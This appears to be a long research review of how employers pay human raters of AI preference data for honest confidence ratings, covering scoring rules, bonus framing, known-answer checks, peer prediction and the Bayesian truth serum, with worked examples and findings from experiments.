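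Some workers didn't understand the confidence scale, which ran from 0 for certainly false to 100 for certainly true, with 50 for totally uncertain. The researchers explained the scale and gave workers two attempts at each of five questions about it. A third of the workers still got at least one question wrong twice, and no payment rule can make a rating honest if the rater doesn't know what the number means.

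Burdea and Woon find that both payment rules improved accuracy among workers without a college degree, but their model implies that this benefit depended on number skills. For an attentive worker without a degree, the binarized rule raises the chance of an exactly correct report by about 10 percentage points over a flat fee if the worker is good with numbers, but by less than one point if the worker is bad with them. The estimates behind this difference are imprecise, but they give little reason to expect payment to make up for poor number skills.

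In a later comparison, however, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. The random-draw method also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort.

People with better number skills made fewer errors under the random-draw method but not under the binarized rule. According to a summary of *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* from the research center that published it, the binarized rule performed poorly at every skill level, and people who found the random-draw method difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, which didn't happen with the binarized rule.

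These results count against the simplest misunderstanding explanation, that people make errors because they can't do the arithmetic. Someone can be good at probability questions and still not see why an honest report gives the best chance of winning the prize under the binarized rule. The Pittsburgh calculator results are consistent with that, since people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer false reports only when a tool combined the two chances for them. Deliberate shading by skilled participants could also produce errors at every skill level, so the pattern doesn't show whether misunderstanding or shading is the cause.

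Burdea and Woon cite a 2021 laboratory study by the economists Ingrid Burfurd and Tom Wilkening, in which people who did better on tests of reflective thinking also gave more accurate reports. The study found no overall difference in accuracy between the random-draw method and unpaid reports. In an earlier experiment by Burfurd and Wilkening, the random-draw method worked less well without the quiz on the instructions.

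### Answering 50 percent without any incentive to do so

The Mechanical Turk workers also judged four factual statements, such as that more Americans work in coal than in solar power. They first marked each statement true or false and later reported how likely it was to be true. This is closer to a rater's task than a question about dice is, because the workers had to judge their own knowledge.

Here the flat fee produced the most answers of exactly 50 percent. The binarized rule lowered the share of these answers by 8.5 percentage points, and workers were about 9 points more likely to lean toward the correct answer. When workers estimated how likely another participant was to be right, it lowered the share of 50 percent answers by 14 points.

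This is the opposite of the Pittsburgh result, and insurance can't explain it, because a worker on a flat fee earns the same whatever she reports. Burdea and Woon suggest that workers may answer 50 percent when they haven't thought about the question, and that a possible bonus makes thinking worth the effort. Poor number skills don't explain the 50 percent answers either, since workers who scored low on those skills gave them less often than others did.

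People also favor the middle in other reports. Burdea and Woon point to a 2020 experiment by Paolo Crosetto and colleagues that used the quadratic rule. Participants learned that an automated bidder was equally likely to bid anywhere in a range, but most reported that some bids inside the range were more likely than those at its ends. Risk aversion gave them no reason to do this, because spreading the probability evenly would have been both honest and safe.

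The economist Zihlmann links distorted reports to a cognitive default, a number people fall back on. The beliefs Zihlmann infers from people's paid reports predict both outcomes and the participants' own behavior better than the reports themselves do. If raters have such a default, some of the pull toward the center would remain even under a perfectly designed payment rule.

### Which explanation is likeliest for paid raters

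Deliberate shading fits some of the Pittsburgh evidence, especially the lottery-ticket choices and the participant who reported 50 percent to guarantee a 75 percent chance, but it fits the Ohio chats badly. Shading is also hard to separate from misunderstanding. Someone who picks the more even pair of tickets because she thinks it gives her a better overall chance is acting on purpose, but she is also mistaken. If seeing the overall chances would change her mind, an employer can help her with a better explanation.

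Misunderstanding therefore seems the most likely main cause of the extra errors under the binarized rule, and showing payment numbers on the screen seems to make the misunderstanding worse. The Mechanical Turk results suggest that poor number skills and lack of effort also cause errors, and would do so even with a flat fee.

Crowdworkers who compare everyday AI answers probably resemble the Mechanical Turk sample most closely. Doctors or programmers hired to judge specialized answers may be closer to the university students in their skill with numbers, though they are older and have more experience judging their own work. Neither comparison is exact, because the participants in these experiments didn't compare AI answers or do the task as a regular job.

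An employer of ordinary crowdworkers would probably learn more about the quality of their ratings from a short test of their number skills and their understanding of the confidence scale than from the choice between these payment rules.

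## How the size and framing of a bonus change reports

At ordinary labeling pay, a rater loses almost nothing by misreporting her confidence. Suppose an employer pays a bonus of up to 10 cents per item under the quadratic rule. A rater who is 80 percent confident but reports 70 percent loses an average of 0.1², or 1 percent, of the maximum bonus, which is a tenth of a cent. At 30 comparisons an hour, doing this every time costs her 3 cents an hour. Reporting 50 percent every time costs her 27 cents an hour, out of the $2.52 she could expect from honest reports.

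Her wage is much larger than any of these sums. The AI company Cohere paid 46 contractors $35 an hour for the human study in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026). In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), 35 workers from Prolific earned $16 an hour to check an AI model's ratings of legal evidence. At that rate, a worker earns a tenth of a cent in less than a quarter of a second.

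A bonus of $1 per item would raise the cost of the same lie to one cent. But an honest rater would then collect about $25 an hour in bonuses, and a rater who always answered 50 percent without reading would collect $22.50. Larger payments can also make reports worse. Armantier and Treich found that multiplying the quadratic rule's payments by ten pulled reports much further toward 50 percent. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, describes a similar result from Charles Holt and Susan Laury. People became more risk averse when real lottery payoffs rose by factors of 20, 50 and 90, but raising imaginary payoffs had little effect.

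An affordable bonus can't do much to enforce honesty. It might make raters read more carefully, but some kinds of bonus give them a reason to misreport.

### Paying for correct choices, passing scores and top scores

The simplest bonus rewards a correct choice. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people read a debate about who was guilty and received $4.50, equivalent to $18 an hour, plus 50 cents if they picked the side that accused the real culprit. Someone who could raise her chance of being right from 60 to 80 percent by thinking harder would gain 10 cents on average. This bonus gives her no reason to report her confidence honestly, since she would earn the same whatever number she gave.

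An employer could instead pay one larger bonus to every rater whose total confidence score passes a threshold. This concentrates the money, but it no longer guarantees that honest reports maximize a rater's expected pay, even if the score comes from a proper scoring rule. If a rater has one item left and is 80 percent sure of her choice, her best report depends on how many points she still needs.

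| Quadratic score she needs | Reports that give her the best chance | Her chance of the bonus | Her chance if she reports 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46% to 54% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 69% to 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.98 | 86% to 100% | 80% | 0% |

A rater who is comfortably ahead should report about 50 percent and take the guaranteed points, but if she is behind, she should exaggerate her confidence. A developer who sees only her ratings can't tell whether she was ahead or behind.

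A prize for the top rater rewards exaggeration more consistently. Imagine ten equally skilled raters who each judge five known-answer items and are 80 percent sure every time. If all ten report honestly, each has a 10 percent chance of winning. If one instead reports 100 percent on every item, she has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five right and beating everyone else, because an honest rater can't score more than 0.96 per item. Her average score falls from 0.84 to 0.80, but her chance of winning more than triples. Over 500 items, luck matters much less and she would almost never win this way, so an employer who wants a contest should run it over a long period.

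### The threat of losing work

Employers also use thresholds to decide who gets work. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which paid $15 an hour for comparing AI answers, required a bachelor's degree, an approval rate of at least 99 percent on Prolific and a score above 80 percent on ten test items. The 2026 debate study required a 100 percent approval rate. When a researcher rejects someone's work, the worker's approval rate can fall, so they may lose access to later jobs as well as the payment for the rejected work.

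The threat of being dropped puts far more of a rater's money at stake than a per-item bonus does. A rater who works 20 hours a week at $15 an hour would lose $300 a week if her employer dropped her, but only 60 cents a week under the 10-cent bonus if she misreported by ten points on every item.

A labeler's response to the risk of losing her job depends on what she thinks the employer checks. If the employer counts only correct choices, her confidence ratings don't affect whether she keeps the job. If she believes it drops people who are often confidently wrong, she has a strong reason to understate her confidence, whatever the bonus formula rewards.

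### Earning a bonus or losing one

An employer can describe the same payment in different ways. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of $1, a rater who reports 80 percent gets 96 cents if she is right and 36 if she is wrong. The employer can describe these amounts as earnings from zero, or as losses of 4 or 64 cents from a starting dollar. The employer could also start her with the 75 cents that a report of 50 percent guarantees, and describe the outcomes as a gain of 21 cents or a loss of 39.

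If a rater cares only about the final amount, the way the bonus is described makes no difference. Under prospect theory, she judges the amount as a gain or loss relative to a starting point. In a common version of the theory, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and the value of either grows with the amount raised to the power 0.88, so each extra cent matters a little less than the one before. For a rater whose true confidence is 80 percent, that version predicts the following reports.

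| Description of the payment | Best report |
|---|---|
| Start at zero and earn up to $1 | 78% |
| Start at $1 and lose up to $1 | 86% |
| Start at 75 cents, gain up to 25 or lose up to 75 | 65% |

When a rater starts with the full dollar, every outcome except a perfect score is a loss, and she will risk a large loss for a good chance of a tiny one. When she starts at 75 cents, she loses money if she is wrong and gains money if she is right, so her dislike of losses makes her more likely to choose the safe report.

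An employer would have to test these predictions on raters. They suggest that deductions don't always make people careful. One deduction scheme encourages overstatement and another encourages understatement, even though each report earns the same amount under both.

### More careful answers and more honest ones

A rater may give a poor confidence rating because she hasn't thought about it or because she reports something other than what she thinks. Healy and Kagel found that nearly everyone answered an easy question honestly even under a rule that rewarded exaggeration, which suggests carelessness may be the bigger problem. Online workers in Burdea and Woon's study also gave fewer answers of exactly 50 percent to factual questions when they could earn a bonus.

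Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, tested how a bonus changes survey answers. They asked 1,000 US residents on Prolific to predict inflation over the next year. Half could not earn a bonus for this forecast. The other half could earn $10 for a perfect forecast, and each percentage point of error halved that amount. For some of them the bonus would definitely depend on this forecast, while for others there was a 50% chance that it would depend on a later one instead. The researchers set the payments so that everyone could expect to earn about the same amount, around $6 in present value.

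| | No bonus on this forecast | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Standard deviation of forecasts | 23.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Forecasts rounded to a whole number | 91% | 77% |

The groups with a bonus on this forecast also spent one to two minutes longer on the survey than the flat-fee group, which took about nine and a half minutes. In a later survey of 514 people, participants gave a single forecast and then spread probabilities over a range of outcomes. The two answers differed by an average of 9.8 percentage points without a bonus and 3.6 points with one. The smaller gap is good evidence that people with the bonus took more care, because a person can only make her own answers agree by paying attention to both.

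The average forecast also moved much closer to the 2.1 percent that professional forecasters expected. But the payment rule could explain part of this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance of 3 percent inflation and a 30 percent chance of 13 percent. Her average expectation is 6 percent, but under the halving rule a forecast of 3 earns about $7 on average and a forecast of 6 earns 90 cents. She therefore has a reason to answer 3 even if her beliefs haven't changed. Some people may also have looked up the answer. In the later survey, 15 percent of those with a bonus reported consulting a source, compared with 8 percent of those without.

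For the probabilities, Drobot and colleagues paid $10 multiplied by the weight a participant had put on the range that turned out to be correct. This is the linear rule again, so participants could expect to earn the most by putting all the weight on the most likely range. Participants with this bonus put less weight on extreme outcomes and more on the range containing the Federal Reserve's forecast. Greater attention or the incentive to exaggerate their confidence could have caused this.

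Paying for only one randomly chosen item prevents hedging, but it may also encourage extreme answers. In the experiment, people whose forecast had only an even chance of counting gave extreme answers more often than people whose forecast was certain to count, although they spent more time on the survey. In labeling, where one item in hundreds might count, the effect on attention could be much weaker. The experiment's stakes were also far larger than those in labeling. The first percentage point of error cost $5, or 5,000 times the cost of a ten-point misreport under a 10-cent bonus.

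Bonuses that increase effort don't always improve judgment. Gneezy describes a 2023 study in Nairobi by Benjamin Enke and colleagues, who offered some participants more than a month's pay for avoiding common reasoning errors. Response times rose by 40 percent, but performance improved only slightly or not at all. In an earlier experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues, modest payments did reduce one common error, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Extra effort probably helps when people can find the right answer by thinking a little longer. An overconfident rater who sincerely believes her rating of 90 percent may take more care and still report 90 percent.

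Gneezy adds that small payments can weaken people's own motivation to do a task well, and that very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. A bonus of a few cents an hour could therefore do some harm if raters take it as a sign that the employer places little value on careful work.

### A model of a company and its raters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyze mathematically how a company should pay for effort it can't see. In their model, a rater chooses how often to judge a pair of answers carefully, and the rest of the time she picks one at random. Careful work takes effort, so she does more of it only if it raises her pay.

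The company can check some of her choices against an expert's, or show her some pairs twice and see whether she chooses the same answer again. If she works carefully on a share η of the items, each check succeeds with probability

(1 + cη) / 2,

where c measures how informative the check is. Expert checks are weak when people have different tastes. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A and the expert is like a random member of that population. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, while a coin flipper agrees 50 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four real preference datasets a company would need to check 100 to 500 items per rater to tell good work from poor work reliably. If a careful rater repeats her own choice 99 percent of the time, as in their main calculations, the company needs far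 fewer duplicates.

The company can then pay a fixed bonus if enough checks succeed, or a bonus that rises in proportion to the share that succeed. Liu and colleagues compare both with the ideal case, where the company sees the labeler's effort directly. When the number of checks, n, is large, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus and 1/n for the proportional one. If those rates held from 100 checks onward, going to 400 would leave about 44 percent of the shortfall under the threshold bonus and 25 percent under the proportional one. No contract's shortfall shrinks faster than 1/n, though another contract might have a smaller shortfall at any given n.

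The threshold bonus does worse because it rewards extra effort mainly near the cutoff. A rater far below the cutoff won't earn the bonus by taking a little more care, and one far above it has already secured the bonus. The rater therefore aims slightly above the cutoff in case of bad luck, but sometimes still misses the bonus despite doing what the company wanted.

That bad luck matters because raters in the model are risk averse. They dislike pay that depends partly on chance, so the company has to compensate them for it, and more checks reduce that chance. If raters were risk neutral, the proportional bonus would reach the ideal with any number of checks, provided the company could set pay as high or low as it needed. A less informative check would only require a steeper bonus.

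The model covers how much effort raters put into choosing between answers. In it, careful raters always report their real preferences and no one gives a confidence rating, so the results don't show how to make such ratings honest. The model also assumes that lazy raters flip a coin, which makes them easier for the company to catch than raters who follow a fixed rule. A lazy rater who always picks the longer answer would pass every repeat check without reading either one. Careful raters may also be less consistent than the model's main calculations assume, as the three-day repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest. Liu and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds when they assume less consistent raters.

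### Human judges of AI debates

Researchers have collected confidence ratings from people who judge debates, in which two AI systems or two people argue for different answers to a question. Judging debates is much more like preference labeling than drawing balls from urns is, and the questions have known answers.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored judges with the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of debate she requested. Without that deduction, the scores look like this:

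| Confidence in chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

The scores determined only a judge's place on a leaderboard, and everyone received an hourly wage regardless of their scores. The 19 participants, mostly university debaters and members of the research team, took turns as debaters and judges on questions about stories that the judges hadn't read.

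Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of debates between people, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. When a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, accuracy was 74 percent and the average gap was 17 points. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time. Under this rule, someone who reports 99 percent confidence and is right 88 percent of the time scores −0.81 on average, compared with −0.53 for reporting 88 percent.

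The judges' screen showed the score they would get for either outcome, much like the display that pulled students' reports toward 50 percent in Pittsburgh. The judges were overconfident above 90 percent in every setting. Below that, they were underconfident in debates between people and overconfident when only one person argued. Their reports weren't consistently pulled toward 50 percent, but the study didn't include judges without the display, so it can't show whether the display had an effect.

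Overconfidence also appeared among less specialized judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people from Prolific judge claims about COVID-19 with help from AI systems. The average squared error of their confidence ratings was 0.231 after a debate between two systems and 0.335 after a discussion with one system that was wrong half the time. On the usual scale, always answering 50 percent would give an error of 0.25, lower than that of the people who consulted a single system. In both conditions, people were most overconfident when their ratings were above 80 percent.

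In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tried the quadratic rule with paid crowdworkers and gave it up. During a week of training, 30 workers saw the correct answer after each judgment, along with an overall quadratic score. The score confused them, and many concluded that they should always report the highest possible confidence. The Pittsburgh students who learned about the payment only from feedback may have made the same mistake.

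Khan and colleagues removed the score, asked the judges for well-calibrated ratings and paid them to play a calibration training game for one to two hours. The judges earned a flat $35 an hour throughout. The researchers describe the resulting ratings as well calibrated, and better calibrated with debate than with a single adviser. The training may explain this, but other features of the study could also have helped. The researchers had kept only 21 of the 30 workers, based on their agreement with other judges and the quality of their written explanations, and the form didn't accept any confidence above 95 percent.

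## Paying for honest ratings when there is no correct answer

Scoring rules need an outcome, but many comparisons have none that settles which answer is better. Two people can read the same pair carefully, disagree about whether flattery is annoying, and both be right about their own taste. An employer who wants to pay for honest confidence ratings then needs a substitute for the truth: a known answer, an expert's verdict, the rater's own choice on another day, or another rater's choice. A rater who wants the money will report how likely she thinks her choice is to match that substitute, even if she is asked for something else.

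The employer needs a substitute for the correct answer on only some items. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to pay for reports that nobody can verify. It notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if the employer has only some chance of scoring a given report. An expert could therefore check a random one in twenty items, but this would divide the incentive by twenty. Under a 10-cent bonus, a ten-point misreport would cost the rater an average of 0.005 cents.

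### Known-answer items and expert verdicts

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test questions with known answers for preference data should have clear answers and look like ordinary work. They use a reward model to find candidates, keeping the pairs where its predicted preference is furthest from 50 percent. In most of the six datasets, the model matched the human choice more than 90 percent of the time on the tenth of pairs with its most confident predictions.

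They tested such items with 90 raters on Prolific, alongside an older kind of check, an instruction to select a particular option. Raters who got every check right were more accurate on ordinary items than raters who missed at least one, and the gap was larger with the disguised items. A rater who is skimming can easily spot an instruction and follow it. The result suggests that disguised items are better for identifying careful raters, but it doesn't show that they make anyone more careful.

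Raters may also learn to recognize disguised items if the employer reuses a small set. They can then take care over those items and rush through the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred items, citing 2018 work by Alessandro Checco and colleagues on how workers can attack these checks.

Clear-cut items are much less useful for checking confidence. An honest, competent rater is nearly certain about all of them, so they can't show whether she is right 60 percent of the time when she reports 60 percent confidence. If she knows that the employer scores only clear cases, she can also enter any number without penalty on a pair that is obviously a matter of taste. To test the middle of the scale, an employer needs difficult items with settled answers, such as a pair of programs, one of which fails in a rare case. But those items test how well she judges correctness,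 and she may be better or worse at predicting her own preferences.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) does not need a settled answer to each question. It shows users replies from two models, one known to be better overall, and uses their preferences to estimate how reliable their labels are. A careful user will sometimes rightly prefer the weaker model's reply, so a single choice is weak evidence of her reliability. The researchers use the estimates to filter and weight labels, not to set pay.

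If an employer scores ratings against an expert's, raters have a reason to predict the expert. The rater in the bread example was 95 percent sure of her own taste, but under this scoring she would report 50 percent because she couldn't judge the chemistry. A developer who wants expert judgment needs the 50, but one who wants to know what users like needs the 95.

Expert checks are also expensive, since a reliable one can take hundreds of items per rater. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on bonus contracts that a company that could afford this every week could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

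Written reasons may be easier to compare with an expert's than ratings are. Wu and Hartline's *Elicitation GPT* (2024) used a language model to score students' reviews of each other's homework against an instructor's review, point by point. These scores tracked students' overall grades better than the instructor's own scores of the reviews did. Wu and Hartline observe that two people who would give different marks can still agree on where the mistakes are. Their method assumes that a reviewer either knows a point or knows nothing about it, so it can't represent a reviewer who is 70 percent sure.

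### The rater's own choice on another day

An employer can show a rater the same pair twice to avoid comparing her with people whose tastes differ, but her consistency depends on how stable her preferences are as well as on how carefully she works. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater who judges 80 percent of items carefully, and would repeat 95 percent of those careful choices, matches herself 86 percent of the time. A rater who judges every item carefully but would repeat only 86 percent of her choices matches herself equally often. The employer can't distinguish the two by consistency alone, and would be wrong to dock the second rater's pay for carelessness. Consistency also doesn't measure correctness, since a rater can make the same mistake twice.

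Scoring a confidence rating against a repeat choice creates another problem, because the rater controls the outcome. If she has no preference between two answers, her honest report is 50 percent, which earns 75 cents on the dollar under the quadratic rule. If she instead reports 100 percent, remembers her choice and repeats it, she earns the full dollar. Repeat choices are more informative when the rater's pay doesn't depend on them.

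### Another rater's choice

The cheapest substitute is a second rater. Suppose a rater reports q, her probability that A is the right choice, and the employer counts the outcome as 1 if another rater chooses A and 0 if not. Let s be the share of other raters she expects to choose A. Under the quadratic rule, her expected pay is

1 − s(1 − s) − (q − s)².

This is the earlier formula with s in place of p. It doesn't include her own belief, so she earns the most by reporting the share of raters she expects to choose A.

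A rater might be 90 percent sure that A is better but expect only 40 percent of others to choose it. She can expect to earn 51 cents on the dollar if she reports 90 percent and 76 cents if she reports 40, so reporting her own view honestly costs her 25 cents. When there is a true answer, misreporting by ten points costs a rater only one cent.

She may also change her choice. If the scale runs from 50 to 100 percent and asks about the answer she picked, she can expect at most 75 cents with A, by reporting 50. If she switches to B and reports 60, she can expect 76 cents. A flat bonus for matching the other rater gives her a stronger incentive to switch, because switching raises her chance of getting the bonus from 40 to 60 percent.

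If everyone knows that 40 percent of raters prefer A, they all do best under the flat bonus to choose B, and the developer sees unanimous support for an answer that 40 percent of them like less. If they give a confidence rating instead, they all report 40 percent for A. The average is correct, but the developer can't see who prefers A or how sure each rater is.

A minority view can reflect knowledge that most people lack. In Lehmann's example, two players earn points if they describe an image with the same word. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Similarly, a rater who notices an error that most people would miss has a reason to ignore it. People who wrongly assume that others share their opinion are more likely to report it, but an employer can hardly count on raters making that mistake.

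Sometimes the developer wants to know what share of people would prefer each answer, either to train a reward model to predict that share or because the project defines "slightly better" as a 75 percent majority. The employer should then ask, "What share of other raters would choose A?" and pay for that prediction. It can collect the rater's own choice as a separate, unscored answer.

The employer can also choose whose answers raters predict. Lehmann describes a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people on Prolific made ten forecasts. Participants rewarded for predicting the forecasts of people with strong track records were more accurate than those who earned nothing for accuracy, and about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes. Lehmann suspects these participants treated the skilled forecasters as a close proxy for the truth. Scoring raters against a careful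 panel might work similarly, though raters would then feel pressure to agree with the panel instead of the majority.

Raters' predictions about each other can reveal that their average opinion is wrong. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, ask people for their own probability and for the average they expect from everyone. Suppose raters are asked whether the chemistry in an answer is correct. One gives a probability of 80 percent and expects an average of 71, and another gives 30 and expects 61. If both agree on what the average would be in each case, it must be 75 when the chemistry is correct and 55 when it is wrong. An actual average of 56 is close to 55, which suggests the chemistry is wrong even though raters lean toward "correct".

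In an experiment on forecasting the prices of digital collectibles, this method beat majority voting. It works only when the question has a correct answer, so it can't settle a question of taste. It also combines people's reports without giving people a reason to be honest.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, tries to reward raters for reporting their true preference even when it is unpopular. The rater reports only her choice. The employer calculates what someone with that preference should expect others to choose, and scores this forecast against another rater's choice.

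Suppose that everyone who reads a pair thinks A is probably the less popular answer. They give a 3/8 chance that half of raters prefer it and a 5/8 chance that only one in ten does. On average, that is 25 percent. A rater who finds that she prefers A has some evidence that A is popular, and by Bayes' rule she should now expect 40 percent of others to choose it. A rater who prefers B should expect 20 percent. The employer therefore enters a forecast of 40 percent for anyone who chooses A and 20 percent for anyone who chooses B. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of $1, the expected payments are:

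| | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who prefers A | $0.76 | $0.72 |
| Rater who prefers B | $0.80 | $0.84 |

Both raters do best by choosing the answer they prefer. The first rater still expects to be in the minority, but she no longer has to hide her preference, because when she chooses A, the employer enters the forecast she believes.

This works only if she expects other raters to be honest. Honesty is what economists call an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her behavior as long as the others keep to theirs, but there are other equilibria. If everyone chooses B without reading, the forecast is always 20 percent and the other rater always picks B, so each person earns 96 cents, compared with an average of 82 cents for honest raters. Choosing B is the best response when everyone else does, so no one has a reason to go back to reading.

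The employer must also know what raters expect for each pair. If it gets those expectations wrong, a rater with an unpopular preference may again earn more by reporting the opposite one.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to learn those expectations from the raters themselves. In the Bayesian truth serum, each rater makes a choice and predicts what share of raters will choose each answer. She then receives two scores. The information score for choosing answer k is

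ln(x_k / ȳ_k),

where x_k is the share of raters who actually chose k and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. An answer scores well if it is more common than raters predicted. The prediction score is

α × Σ x_k ln(y_k / x_k),

where y_k is the rater's own prediction, the sum runs over the possible answers and α is a positive weight chosen by the employer. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

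If half of a large group of honest raters choose A for the same pair, half have predicted 40 percent for A and half have predicted 20 percent. The geometric mean of these predictions is √(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.28, so the score for A is ln(0.5/0.28) = 0.57. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| | Half of raters choose A | One in ten chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Information score for A | 0.57 | −0.76 |
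| Information score for B | −0.33 | 0.15 |

A rater who prefers A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that half the group agrees with her. She expects 0.75 × 0.57 − 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.24 if she chooses A, and −0.21 if she chooses B. A rater who prefers B thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that A is that popular, so she expects 0.03 if she chooses B and −0.43 if she chooses A. Both raters do best by answering honestly, and the employer does not need to know the 3/8 or the 5/8.

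Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, list four conditions for this result:

- Raters start with the same beliefs about how popular each answer is.
- Those beliefs treat all raters alike, so two people with the same preference draw the same conclusions from it.
- Once the real popularity is fixed, one rater's preference gives no further information about another's.
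- The group is large.

Preference projects would often violate these conditions. HelpSteer2 had three to five ratings per pair, which is not a large group. Lehmann does describe later versions of the method that work with as few as two or three people, but he also notes that in existing datasets, people often start with very different beliefs.

The incentive to be honest can disappear even when the conditions hold. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes two such cases from Prelec's work. In one, everyone already knows how popular each answer is, so a rater learns nothing more about this from her own preference. In the other, people give the same answer for different reasons. This could easily happen in the bread example, where one rater might choose A because she dislikes flattery and another because she trusts its chemistry.

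The truth serum also has dishonest equilibria. Kong and Schoenebeck restate Prelec's theorem that honest groups have a higher average information score than groups in any other equilibrium. In the example, honest raters average 0.08, while raters who all choose B and predict that everyone will do so get zero. But if α is 1, the raters' combined scores sum to zero in both cases, so the group gains nothing by being honest. Lehmann cites work showing that some dishonest equilibria pay at least as well as honesty.

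Neither method pays directly for a confidence rating. The truth serum works only with answers from a fixed list, so an employer would have to offer levels such as "below 60 percent", "60 to 80" and "above 80". A rater would then need to be able to infer something from her own level about how many others chose it, and a private feeling of doubt may be only weak evidence of that.

### What people did

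Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested peer prediction with nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. In each round, players secretly received one of two kinds of candy and claimed to have one or the other. The chance of each candy depended on a house they couldn't see, so receiving one kind made it more likely that others had it too. In the first version, three players played 20 rounds, and each player's pay depended on her claim and that of one other player:

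| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| She claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| She claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If everyone is honest, players average 91 cents a round. If everyone always claims M&M's, they get $1.50. By the end, about 46 percent of groups had settled on M&M's and at most 5 percent on honesty. The researchers then tried a rule for four players that paid each only 15 cents when all the claims matched, while players averaged 50 cents if everyone was honest. Almost no group settled on a single claim, but none settled on honesty either. When players earned a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

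Cheating was easy in the game because players saw a summary of the others' claims after every round, and the instructions told them they could claim either candy. Honesty also took no effort, whereas judging two long answers does, so a flat fee might do worse in labeling. Raters who can't see one another's choices would find it harder to coordinate, but they could still all learn to pick the longer answer.

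Lehmann points out that researchers testing the truth serum usually tell participants that honesty will earn them the most and don't explain the scores, so most of these experiments test the effect of that statement. It does seem to make answers more honest. In one of the experiments by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people were asked what share of their earnings they would donate. They said 77 percent when nothing depended on the answer, and 47 percent when told that the truth serum would reward honesty. People who really had to donate gave 44 percent. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, hired online workers to analyze content, and according to Lehmann the statement improved their accuracy more than a proper scoring rule did.

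These results provide little evidence about the formula, since an employer could make the same statement and pay everyone equally. Weaver and Prelec came closer to testing the formula in an experiment without the statement. Participants saw only their scores as they said which names they recognized, and over time they claimed to recognize fewer invented names.

### Whether raters could follow the rules

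A third of Burdea and Woon's online workers had trouble with a scale from 0 to 100, so few raters are likely to follow a payment rule that uses logarithms and geometric means. Simple versions of peer prediction are easier to understand. In *Trick or Treat*, workers read an 11-page illustrated tutorial, and 79 percent of those who then attempted a quiz on the rules passed it. But understanding the payments also helped them see that they could earn more by ignoring their candy.

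An employer could promise raters that honesty pays best and leave out the explanation, an approach that produced the most accurate reports in Pittsburgh. The promise is true under the binarized rule whatever other people do. Under the truth serum, it is true only if the others are honest and Prelec's assumptions hold, and Lehmann cites a study in which honest participants did not earn the most. He worries that such promises are deceptive and that people will stop believing them.

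Peer betting, by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, may be the easiest of these methods to explain. The employer announces a share, such as 25 percent. Choosing A is a bet that more than 25 percent of raters will choose A, and choosing B is a bet that fewer will. In the running example, a rater who prefers A expects 40 percent of raters to choose A, and one who prefers B expects 20 percent, so both bet honestly. If the employer announced 50 percent, both would choose B, and the minority view would again go unreported.

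In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, participants could do extra work to get clues about which of two boxes was the right one. The researchers explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was best. Participants paid by peer betting did more of this work than those paid a flat fee, but less than those paid for being right. In a second study, however, people said they understood the task less well with peer betting.

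### Recent work on preference data

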